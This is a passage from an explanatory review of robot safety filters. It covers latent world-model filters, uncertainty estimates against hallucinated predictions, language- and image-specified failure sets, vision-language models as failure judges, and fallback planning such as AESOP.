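| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with failures from 18 to 10, and every run was still completed. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. The difference between the latent filter and the stricter SQRL filter is much clearer, because blocks toppled about as often with SQRL, but it prevented most of the lifts.

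For the bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories with a real arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled sweets. To get a task policy that would reliably make mistakes, they trained one on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that no demonstration included a spill.

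With an open bag, this weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

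The same filter worked with a person at the controls. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed a sideways movement and did not interfere when the person held the bag by its open end.

The figures for the weak policy count spills, so they don't distinguish a safe lift from a stall, where the robot never lifts the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the same task and records stalls, spills and safe lifts separately. Its filter corrects the action gradually, as the control barrier function did for the braking robot. To find a small correction, the filter scores thousands of candidate actions, which takes about 10 milliseconds because it doesn't run the world model for each one.

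Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a recorded unsafe lift with objects that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills when only the appearance changed, with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and so move differently. With the classic M&M's, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder, which others had pretrained on a large image collection, represents the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags. The transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

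### Safe outcomes that the model makes up

A latent filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. Missing data can make it too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the car's recordings, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

Failures missing from the training data have the opposite effect. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model's training data contain no recording of a car entering the rectangle. When the model predicts the result of driving into it, the predicted car jumps to a safe position elsewhere. Researchers call such a plausible but unfounded prediction a hallucination. A filter that relies on this one would let the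 car drive into the rectangle.

Hallucinations are hard to detect from the predicted state, because the world model tends to turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking outputs. A picture of a car in a safe position can look ordinary even when the step that led there was unusual. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, Seo and colleagues used density estimates to identify unfamiliar predictions. The filter had a balanced accuracy of 77% when the estimate used the latent state alone, and 92% when it also used the action.

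Training makes the problem worse. The safety policy learns to choose the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates most. Suppose all ten ways of pulling a bag would cause a spill, but the model predicts a spill for only nine of them. The policy will choose the tenth. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* describes this as the policy exploiting errors in the model, and adopts the remedy that Seo and colleagues propose.

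*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes prediction errors in the encoder, in the predicted dynamics and in the decoder, which turns latent states back into images. It derives a warning signal for each type of error from the world model itself.

Some failures depend on things the images do not show. For example, an ordinary camera cannot distinguish a hot pan from a cold one, so no amount of video will teach the filter which pan to keep away from a child. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows in experiments that a latent controller can behave unsafely when its latent state lacks a variable that determines safety.

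### Counting ignorance as a failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy is a filter called UNISafe, which treats a prediction as a failure if the world model has too little data to support it. The filter measures this lack of support with a separate ensemble of five or ten networks, each of which predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next latent state. The ensemble is separate because training several copies of a large world model would be slow, and doing so gave less reliable estimates in their tests.

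The measure is the Jensen-Rényi divergence. Let p₁ to p_K be the K predicted distributions and p̄ their average. Then

u = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ), with H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz

H is a form of entropy, which is larger for a more spread-out distribution. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the noise that the networks predict. The difference is largest when the networks are each confident but contradict one another. For normal distributions, the difference has an exact formula, so the robot does not need to draw samples.

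The three networks that predicted the tilt of a cup are an example of how it behaves. The last row of the table repeats the case where their predictions were confident but different, and the middle row has the same predictions with much more noise.

| Predicted tilts | Standard deviation of each | Total variance | Divergence u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°, 2°, 2° | 3° | 9 | 0 |
| −5°, 2°, 9° | 10° | 132.7 | 0.15 |
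| −5°, 2°, 9° | 0.5° | 32.9 | 1.10 |

The middle row has the largest total variance but a small divergence, because predictions that each allow for an error of 10 degrees hardly conflict. In the last row, the divergence reaches log 3, its maximum for three networks.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on recordings held out of training, 100 for a simulated arm and 30 for a real one. As with the failure detectors, this limits false alarms on familiar data but guarantees nothing about unfamiliar data. In the car test without recorded failures, the filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe at the calibrated threshold and 56% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

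The filter then uses a new margin function:

l̃(z, u) = min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. Suppose the classifier gives a predicted state a margin of 0.8, the threshold is 0.5, κ is 1 and the divergence is 0.9. The new margin is min{0.8, −0.4} = −0.4, so the state counts as a failure even though nothing in it looks wrong.

Seo and colleagues solve the recursion again with this margin. The new V is negative in any state from which the robot can't avoid entering unfamiliar territory, whereas a simple alarm would go off only once the robot was already there. The safety policy also learns to escape through actions whose results the model can predict. If the uncertainty of even that policy's action exceeds the threshold, the robot halts.

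### What the extra caution achieves

The benefit depends on how complete the recordings are. Seo and colleagues gave the car 1,000 recordings of an expert driver who never entered the unsafe set, and added between 0 and 1,000 recordings of random driving, some of which included collisions with the obstacle. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy in distinguishing safe from unsafe states.

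| Random recordings | Latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

The ordinary latent filter did no better than guessing when the data contained no crashes. The uncertainty estimate no longer made a difference with 500 random recordings.

The car experiment also needed an exception. Everything outside the recorded area was unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have counted it as a failure when a car dodged the obstacle and left that area. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to switch off the penalty for unfamiliarity there. A robot in a kitchen has no equivalent way to tell which unfamiliar places are harmless.

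In the larger simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of the task policy. Over 1,000 random starts, the unfiltered policy failed in 41% of runs. The latent filter reduced this to 30% and UNISafe to 20%.

UNISafe intervened 37.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the latent filter. Safe successes rose only from 68% to 72%, while unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. Most of the additional failures that UNISafe prevented therefore became unfinished runs, which is a reasonable tradeoff if a failure breaks something but a poor one if the robot can just try again.

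A variant that did not separate noise from ignorance failed in 18% of runs, slightly less often than UNISafe. But it left 28% of runs unfinished and succeeded in 54%, less often than the robot with no filter. This comparison is the study's best evidence for using the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which makes the filter less obstructive at about the same level of safety.

Seo and colleagues repeated the test with a second task policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, and with blocks of varied size, weight and friction. The table gives the share of failed runs, with unfinished runs in brackets.

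| Task policy and blocks | No filter | Latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, standard blocks | 41% (1%) | 30% (1%) | 20% (8%) |
| Original policy, varied blocks | 52% (0%) | 49% (0%) | 22% (14%) |
| Imitation policy, standard blocks | 44% (4%) | 51% (7%) | 15% (28%) |
| Imitation policy, varied blocks | 58% (25%) | 62% (20%) | 31% (31%) |

The ordinary latent filter caused more failures when used with the imitation policy. A likely reason is that the recordings came from the original policy, so the imitation policy moved the arm into states that the world model had rarely been trained on. A filter meant to work with any task policy still depends on which policy produced its data.

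Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The 720 training recordings included 90 collapses. They then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the latent filter, even though the latent filter had a higher safety threshold to offset its inflated values.

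Since every replayed sequence was known to end in a collapse, the replays don't show how often UNISafe would obstruct a good move. In a separate demonstration, a person could still tilt and extract blocks while the filter was active. The tower's arrangement also stayed the same throughout, apart from small shifts. With a different tower, UNISafe could detect that the situation was unfamiliar but could not reliably guide the robot through it.

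### Who may try something new

A robot that avoids every unfamiliar action will not learn which ones are harmless, so its uncertainty about them stays high and it keeps avoiding them. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could use the same uncertainty as a reward, so that a robot explores where its model is weakest. The robot would then seek out the states that UNISafe is designed to avoid, so it could not explore this way and use UNISafe at the same time.

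One solution is to explore where failure does little harm. Researchers can let a Jenga tower fall 90 times and clean up 150 spills in a laboratory, then install the filter in robots elsewhere. But a laboratory will not contain everything that a household does. Another solution is to begin with small, reversible actions, such as lifting a cup by a centimetre. UNISafe cannot prioritise these, because u measures how poorly the model can predict an action, not how much harm a wrong prediction could do. If a careful lift and a violent pull are equally unfamiliar, the filter rejects both.

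Some of a filter's unnecessary caution comes from the latent state itself. If a safe and an unsafe situation have almost the same latent state, a filter can't reject the unsafe one without also rejecting the safe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* quantifies this overlap by grouping recorded steps with similar latent states and actions into cells. It defines the overlap as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

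Suppose engineers have recorded 100 safe pushes of a ball past a block, and 30 of them are in cells that also contain an unsafe push, so the overlap is 30%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe pushes must reject at least those 30 safe ones. A filter that distinguishes cases within a cell can reject fewer safe pushes, but it cannot separate two situations that have exactly the same latent state.

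The study compares three designs in a simulated navigation task. The first trains the safety classifier on top of a finished world model, as Nakamura and colleagues did with the Skittles. The second uses the safety labels while training the world model. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged. When all three had the same limit on accepted hazards, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Designers can therefore avoid some of a filter's refusals without new recordings, although a second encoder can't recover anything the camera missed.

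### Confident and wrong

UNISafe relies on its networks disagreeing where the world model is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a case where the model is wrong but the networks agree. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery area in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The divergence between the networks' predictions stayed low throughout the area, because they had all learned the old speed from the same recordings. UNISafe let the car hit the obstacle. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues, which checks its safety value only against a later output of the same network, did too.

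Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures, after each step, the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a radius, then searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest safety value. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery area, the errors grew, and the filter found low safety values nearby and steered the car away in time.

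The radius has an upper limit, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any real situation. The filter begins each run at this limit, before it has any errors to learn from. From then on, it can react to a wrong prediction only after the error has occurred. Starting to lift a bag of M&M's slowly might reveal the stiffer material in time, but a sharp pull probably would not.

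*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that derive uncertainty from a model's own predictions. It tested seventeen of them and found that when the world changed, their uncertainty estimates hardly moved or moved in the wrong direction. Its alternative is to train the world model to estimate the uncertainty of each predicted step. This uncertainty accumulates over an imagined run, and new observations can raise it.

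UNISafe suits actions that nobody recorded, such as pushing a Jenga block sideways, because the networks have no shared data there to make their predictions agree. When the world has changed since the recordings, for example because a floor has been polished, a check against observations is more suitable.

### Detecting danger and choosing an action

When a filter overrides an action, it has to replace it with a better one. But a filter can detect a dangerous state without being able to identify the safest action. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, measures the two abilities separately, using only simulation.

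Bolla's filter works with VLA policies, which can propose different motions for the same image and instruction. The filter first simulates the motion the policy would normally carry out. If this motion breaks a safety rule, the filter simulates 15 alternatives from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two fallback motions, a short lift and a lift away from the nearest object. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot moves an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 millimetres or tilts a carried object too far.

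Bolla tested three policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and one of them on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions of those tasks. With an exact copy of the simulator as its world model, the filter raised the share of safe runs for every policy, by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. On the longer LIBERO tasks, for example, the policy π0.5 went from 70.5% safe runs to 94.0%, while its task success rate fell from 88% to 83%.

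Bolla then trained networks, called critics, to predict whether a motion would break a rule. The AUROC measures their performance as the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe motion gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect critic scores 1. With all states pooled, the critics scored up to 0.864. For ranking the 16 motions available in a single state, the critics that took the motion into account scored only 0.551 to 0.560.

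An invented example shows how both figures can be true of the same critic. It gives every motion in a state the same score:

| State | Unsafe motions | Safe motions | Risk score for all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass at the edge of the table | 12 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Nearly empty table | 1 | 15 | 0.1 |

Over both states, this critic has an AUROC of 0.86, because most of the unsafe motions belong to the state with the glass. Within either state its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help the robot choose a motion. One of Bolla's critics worked this way. It received no information about the motion, and its overall score of 0.864 was as high as any other critic's.

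Models that predict the future explicitly did not rank motions much better. A learned dynamics model scored 0.571, and a latent world model similar to the one used for the Skittles scored about 0.45. Cosmos Policy, which predicts video, had a median error of 6.5 millimetres for the positions of objects the robot disturbed. Assuming the objects did not move gave an error of 5.8 millimetres.

Even the simulator becomes much less useful if its starting state is slightly wrong. With a median error of 2.35 millimetres in object positions, it still detected unsafe motions intended by the policy with an AUROC of 0.95. But when a safe alternative existed, it selected one in only 61% of cases, compared with 100% without the error and 28% for a random choice. When the filter controlled the robot, an error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain in one set of tasks and 34% in another.

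These results are a problem for latent filters, since a safety policy has to find the best action in the robot's current state. But Bolla did not test the filters of Nakamura or Seo and their colleagues. Sixteen motions from one policy may also differ by only a few millimetres, and choosing between them is probably harder than choosing between a sharp pull and a slow one.

The critics also had few useful examples to learn from. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe motions, and all came from one policy. A critic trained on more such decisions might rank motions better. The simulator isn't a practical substitute, because it needs a perfect copy of the robot's surroundings. When the intended motion was unsafe, the filter took 5 to 8 seconds to find a replacement, but the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

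Ranking may matter less than the main results suggest. In a further test with π0.5, Bolla removed the 15 alternatives and let the filter choose only between the intended motion and the two fallbacks, both simple lifting motions. The share of safe runs was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's in one set of tasks and within 3.5 in the other. The robot could get most of the benefit from the fallbacks if it could predict when they were safer than the intended motion.

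## Telling the robot what counts as a failure

Bolla's filter could classify a motion as unsafe because someone had written the rules it checked. A robot without the right rule can do harm even if it predicts its own motion exactly.

Suppose the braking robot drives down a hall at 10 m/s towards a wall 30 metres away. Someone has hung caution tape across the hall, 12 metres ahead of the robot and high enough for it to pass underneath. The robot needs 10 metres to stop, so its safety value is 30 − 10 = 20 metres and the filter lets it drive on. The mistake is that the failure set does not include the taped-off area. With that area included, the safety value is 12 − 10 = 2 metres, and the robot has to brake almost at once. A better dynamics model wouldn't help, because the floor is dry and the brakes work as modelled. More training images wouldn't help either, because the detector already labels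 the tape correctly. As with the coffee on the floor, neither a disturbance estimate nor a novelty detector would reveal the mistake.

Bajcsy lists the failure set as one of four ingredients of a safety filter, along with the state, the dynamics and the model of the opponent. She illustrates constraints that nobody gave the robot with photographs of caution tape in Brazil, a graffiti artist's ladder in Germany and road works in Pittsburgh. A workshop at the robotics conference ICRA (2025) called such constraints "intangible" because people often state them implicitly, abstractly or incompletely. As she points out in her abstract for the workshop, a failure set can in theory be any set of states. Writing one down is difficult for a requirement such as handing over a sharp object with the edge facing away.

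### A remark that changes the map

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a person add to the failure set while the robot is driving. The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture and a safety value computed from it. When the person tells it to avoid the area surrounded by caution tape, the software takes four steps:

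1. A vision-language model searches the camera image for whatever the remark describes and draws a box around it.
2. The software uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor.
3. It adds this patch of floor to the failure set.
4. A solver updates the safety value, starting from the old one.

Starting from the old value saves time because the new patch changes the value only in states from which the robot might enter it.

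Santos and colleagues tested the method in two simulated rooms, one with a workout area and one with an expensive rug, and on a small wheeled robot that had to stay out of a taped-off area. In all three scenes the robot obeyed the remark and reached its goal, while a robot that was not given the remark drove through the area. The detour raised the real robot's travel time from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds. They report a single outcome per scene, so the results do not establish a success rate.

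A planner that received the same remark but had no safety filter did worse. It collided in the workout room, and in the other room it slowed down, found no way around the rug and drove over it.

Even with the filter, the remark has to come early enough. When it came 9 seconds into the drive, the robot could turn in time with the filter but not with the planner alone. When it came at 12 seconds, even the filter could not keep the robot out of the area and could only steer it out as fast as possible. Updating the safety value took 3 seconds in this test, during which a robot at the simulated top speed of 1 m/s travels 3 metres. The braking robot would travel 30 metres in that time and need another 10 to stop, so someone would have to mention the tape while the robot was still at least 40 metres away.

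### Rules about speed

An instruction to move slowly near a bed depends on the robot's speed as well as its position, so a forbidden patch of floor can't express it. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a large language model, to fill in a template for each instruction. The template names an object, a distance to keep from it, and limits on speed and turning. For a speed limit, the margin is the limit minus the robot's speed, so it is negative when the robot is too fast. For an instruction to be careful near the stairs, the software takes the larger of the distance margin and the speed margin. The result is negative, and counts as a failure, only if the robot is both too close and too fast.

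In each control cycle, Feng and colleagues' filter simulates 50 sequences of controls, refines the best one, and uses the sequence with the largest minimum margin over a short horizon. Because the filter doesn't solve for the safety value in advance, it can apply a new kind of rule immediately. It has no formal guarantee beyond the horizon, so they rely on the robot's ability to stop within a few steps.

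Feng and colleagues tested their method in simulation, with noise-free sensors and five runs per instruction. The robot respected the constraint in at least 93% of runs in every category of instruction. The researchers also combined their filter with the box-drawing detector that Santos and colleagues had used. For forbidden zones, the boxes were so large that they kept the robot from its goal in 45% of runs, compared with 5% for Feng and colleagues' method, which traces each object's outline.

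### A picture of the outcome to avoid

Some outcomes are easier to show than to describe. In *AnySafe*, a robot arm sweeps small objects across a table, and the user supplies an image of an arrangement to avoid. A latent filter with a fixed failure classifier would need retraining for each new constraint. AnySafe instead defines the margin by comparing the current scene with the user's image:

l(z, c) = −sim(z, c)

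Here z and c are vectors that represent the scene and the image, and sim is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The more the scene resembles the image, the lower the margin. A scene counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ.

Two images can resemble each other for irrelevant reasons, such as the arm being in the same position. The researchers therefore train a small network, called the projector, on labelled images so that similarity depends on where the objects are. In a test with a simulated car, leaving out the projector lowered balanced accuracy from 94% to 76%.

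Conformal prediction then sets δ. Suppose a user picks nine pairs of images, where both images in a pair show the same failure, and the least similar pair has a similarity of 0.6. For 90% coverage, δ is −0.6, so every scene with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the user's image counts as a failure. A new pair that the user would consider the same failure will pass this threshold with at least 90% probability. This limits missed failures, whereas the thresholds of the earlier failure detectors limited false alarms. The guarantee covers only the comparison of images, and the learned safety value can still be wrong.

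The training program picks a random recorded image as the outcome to avoid in each imagined run, so that the safety value works for any image. The resulting filter kept the simulated car safe in runs from 92% of starting states, about the same as a filter trained for a single obstacle position (91%).

On the real arm, the researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden arrangement. With the AnySafe filter, fewer than 2% of states came closer to that arrangement than the permitted distance. The researchers also compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region of the table. When the user's image showed objects between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

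The user's image has to resemble those in the world model's training data. The labels used to train the projector also determine which features of the image matter. A projector trained on the positions of objects would probably ignore a crack in a cup, even if the user chose the image because of the crack.

### One filter for written constraints

A VLA policy may violate a constraint even when the constraint is in its instruction, which would be the simplest place to put it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* gives two examples. In one, the policy π0.5 was instructed not to hit or grasp any object, but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

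In the study, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai therefore train a separate filter that takes the constraint as text. The vision-language part of π0.5 turns two camera images, the constraint and the arm's position into 968 vectors, and the filter uses their average. Reinforcement learning trains the filter to compute a safety value from this average, so the same scene can have different values under different constraints. If the proposed action is unsafe, the filter samples alternatives and picks the safe one closest to the original.

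The filter was tested on three simulated tasks. In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal while avoiding one or two named objects, such as a wine bottle. In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table under the same kind of constraint. In Stack Blocks, the constraint names the block to grasp next, and the unfiltered controller always starts with the wrong one. The results table compares one general filter with a set of specialised filters, each trained for a single constraint. All the filters used camera images and were tested in 50 scenes per task.

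| Task | Measure | No filter | Specialised filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | scenes with a collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Safe Grab | block delivered | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe | scenes with a collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe | dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Three blocks | correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Three blocks | stack completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |
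| Four blocks | correct order | 0% | 50% | 64% |
| Four blocks | stack completed | 0% | 2% | 0% |

With 50 scenes, a difference of 10 percentage points could be due to chance, so the general filter was roughly as good as the specialised ones, though neither kind was reliable. In Safe Grab, the general filter also collided in 46% of scenes when it received exact object positions and a numerical code for the constraint, so language was not the main problem there. In Safe Wipe, exact information reduced collisions from 72% to 48%.

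One experiment checked whether the filter responds to the sentence or simply avoids everything. Each scene had two objects, and the sentence named only one of them. The controller steered the arm towards each object in turn.

| Task and objects | Touched the unnamed object | Touched the named object |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, familiar | 74% | 26% |
| Safe Grab, new | 60% | 52% |
| Safe Wipe, familiar | 56% | 38% |
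| Safe Wipe, new | 70% | 56% |

The study describes its results with new objects as partial transfer. But in Safe Grab, the difference between named and unnamed objects shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, so the filter barely distinguished them.

With new block colours, the share of correct orders stayed at 82% for three blocks but fell from 64% to 44% for four. The three-block result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter could ignore the sentence and still do well by always steering towards the farther block. One block is the base, and of the other two, the wrong one always starts nearer to the gripper.

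The filter in this form is also too slow for a real robot. Sampling and checking alternatives takes about 220 milliseconds, but the controller needs a new action every 50 milliseconds. In the experiments, the simulator paused until each computation finished. Using the safety policy's action directly takes about 43 milliseconds and gave similar collision rates, although the robot completed fewer stacks of three blocks.

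### Vision-language models as judges of failure

In all three tasks, the filter learned from distances that the simulator provided. No such distance exists for a spilled drink or a heavy object on a fragile surface, so a vision-language model that could detect failures in images would be useful.

To test this, the same study recorded 5,000 trajectories of π0.5 in simulated scenes with obstacles near its path. At least one violation occurred in 88.6% of the trajectories. The researchers drew 250 frames with a violation and 250 without from the recordings, and gave the frames and the constraint to eleven models. The table shows six of these models.

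| Model | Violations recognised | Safe frames recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 95% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Qwen3-VL-8B classified every frame as safe and still had an overall accuracy of 50%. Gemini had the highest accuracy, 76%, but missed 44% of the violations. If engineers trained a safety value on Gemini's labels, the missed violations would count as safe outcomes, and the safety policy might steer towards them.

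Sequences of ten frames did not help; Gemini recognised only 38% of those that contained a violation. Part of the problem is basic perception, since most of the models identified the object in the gripper less than half the time. Some violations may also be hard to see, because the labels came from the simulator's contact records and a light touch changes little in an image. The study concludes that such models might help label training data but are not reliable enough to define the failure set of a running filter.

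### A proof about the wrong failure set

With all these methods, the safety guarantee depends on a model interpreting the scene correctly. If the detector misses the caution tape, the solver will correctly compute a safety value, but for a hall without tape.

The researchers largely accept this. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous instructions and missed objects lead to incorrect safety sets. Their template at least lets a person inspect how the software interpreted an instruction. In 60 attempts, GPT-4o completed the template correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight times. Santos and colleagues call for calibrating the vision-language model's output. *AnySafe* calibrates its image comparison but assumes that errors in the learned safety value are small. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* states that its filter does not guarantee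 that the robot will satisfy the constraint, and suggests combining it with methods that translate sentences into formal specifications.

Calibration can correct a detected region that is slightly too small. Engineers could photograph 19 taped-off areas, measure how far each one extends beyond the region the detector finds, and enlarge future regions by the largest of these distances. The enlarged region would cover a new area of the same kind with at least 95% probability. But if the detector misses the tape completely in even one of the 19 photographs, no finite enlargement gives that guarantee.

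### Vague, conflicting and missing constraints

A vague remark can make the failure set much too large. When the user told the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the region Santos and colleagues obtained had 0.83 times the true area. With "exercise station", it had 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. For the rug, all the wordings they tried gave about the right area. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, two instructions stated only a general concern, such as that fruit can fall from the trees. The robot respected them in all ten runs but reached its goal in only six.

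A sentence can also fail to match the scene. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai told their filter to grasp a cube of a certain colour when only a cylinder had that colour. The order was correct in 64% of runs, so the filter often treated the cylinder as the target. They point out that whether it should do so or refuse depends on what the user meant.

Two clear constraints can conflict. Suppose a robot must stay off a rug and away from a vase, and the passage is too narrow for both. It can drive 0.3 metres onto the rug or enter the vase's safety zone by 0.1 metres. The smallest margins on these two routes are −0.3 and −0.1, so the safest policy, which maximises the smallest margin, goes towards the vase. The margins don't measure how bad each mistake is. Feng and colleagues instruct their language model to ask the user about conflicts, but they tested only compatible combinations, such as avoiding a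 table and driving slowly on a carpet. In the manipulation study, the arm sometimes avoided one named obstacle and hit another next to it.

These filters guard against a hazard only if someone mentions it, so a person has to notice the tape, realise that the robot has no rule about it and speak up in time. Alternatively, a model can propose the constraints. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that keeps a collection of safety rules and selects those that apply to the current task and scene before the robot plans. A second model then inspects the plan, suggests corrections and lists all the constraints it classifies as applicable. The system adds new ones to the collection for later tasks.

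This could cover hazards that the user overlooks, but only if the inspecting model recognises them. The eleven models that judged simulated frames had an easier task, because their prompt named the object to protect, but even the most accurate one missed more than 40% of violations.

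## What to do when the situation is not understood

Whether people or models write the list of constraints, a robot will sometimes meet a hazard that is not on it. A monitor may detect that something is unusual without identifying what is wrong, and the robot still has to do something. A fallback is the action or policy that takes over when the task policy looks unsafe or the robot cannot interpret the situation. The most familiar fallback is to stop.

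### When stopping is safe

A fallback must meet three conditions. The robot must have a safe state to go to. It must be able to reach that state from its current position and speed. The state must also stay safe in the situation that set off the alarm for as long as the robot has to remain there.

Stopping meets all three conditions for an arm above an empty table. The brakes can hold the arm still, it comes to rest within a second or so, and nothing gets worse while it waits. If the same arm stops halfway through pouring from a jug, the third condition is not met, because the water keeps flowing.

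A quadrotor in flight cannot safely switch off its motors. If they stop 10 metres above the ground, it falls for 1.4 seconds and lands at 14 m/s. It can hover, but only until the battery runs out. It can stand safely on clear ground indefinitely, so it needs a clear landing spot within range.

A robot may be able to stop but not stay safe once it has stopped. For a car near a level crossing, this depends on a few metres. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, needs 10 metres to stop, and receives an alarm 6 metres before a crossing that is 8 metres wide. If it brakes fully, it stops with its front 4 metres into the crossing, where a train may hit it. If it drives on, it clears the crossing in just under two seconds, as long as the road beyond is free.

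The third condition is the hardest to check, because the robot has to judge it in a situation it has just failed to understand.

### An escape computed in advance

The safest policy from a reachability calculation provides a fallback for every state in the model, and the Munich researchers' fail-safe trajectories provide one for each planning cycle. Both meet the first two conditions, since the robot continues its task only while an escape remains. They meet the third only where the model is accurate, so an escape that relies on braking may fail if weak brakes set off the alarm.

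A simple fallback depends on fewer assumptions. Bolla's simulated arms got most of their safety benefit from two short lifting motions, which the filter could try when none of the policy's proposals was safe. But lifting doesn't help an arm that is reaching under a shelf, so even a simple fallback must be checked against the surroundings.

### Keeping several ways out open

The right escape route can depend on what has gone wrong. A delivery drone should divert if its landing pad is on fire, but not if an unfamiliar object such as a keyboard is on the ground nearby. A large language model can often distinguish such cases, but it takes seconds to answer, and the drone is still moving. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that keeps several escape routes open until the model answers.

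Engineers first choose recovery sets, regions in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as a field where the drone can land. AESOP then works as follows:

1. An object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small language model turns the description into a vector.
2. A fast detector compares this vector with those from earlier, normal flights. It raises an alarm if even the closest matches are less similar than is usual for normal observations.
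3. After an alarm, a large language model reads the description and chooses either to continue or to go to one of the recovery sets.
4. While that model is working, the drone makes only movements that keep the recovery sets on offer within reach.

The fourth step relies on the planner. During normal flight it maintains one path to the goal and at least one to a recovery set. All these paths begin with the same action. The recovery paths also share their first K seconds, where K is the longest time the large model should need. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch and branches off when the model's answer arrives.

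Suppose a drone flies at 2.5 m/s and must wait 1.5 seconds for an answer about where to go. If it keeps its speed, it travels 3.75 metres in that time and passes the 3-metre point beyond which it can no longer reach a landing field. AESOP slows the drone down so that it can still reach the field when the answer arrives.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a delivery drone with K set to 1.5 seconds. In 500 scenarios, AESOP always got the drone to the recovery region that the language model chose. A planner that kept a recovery path ready but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a path only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

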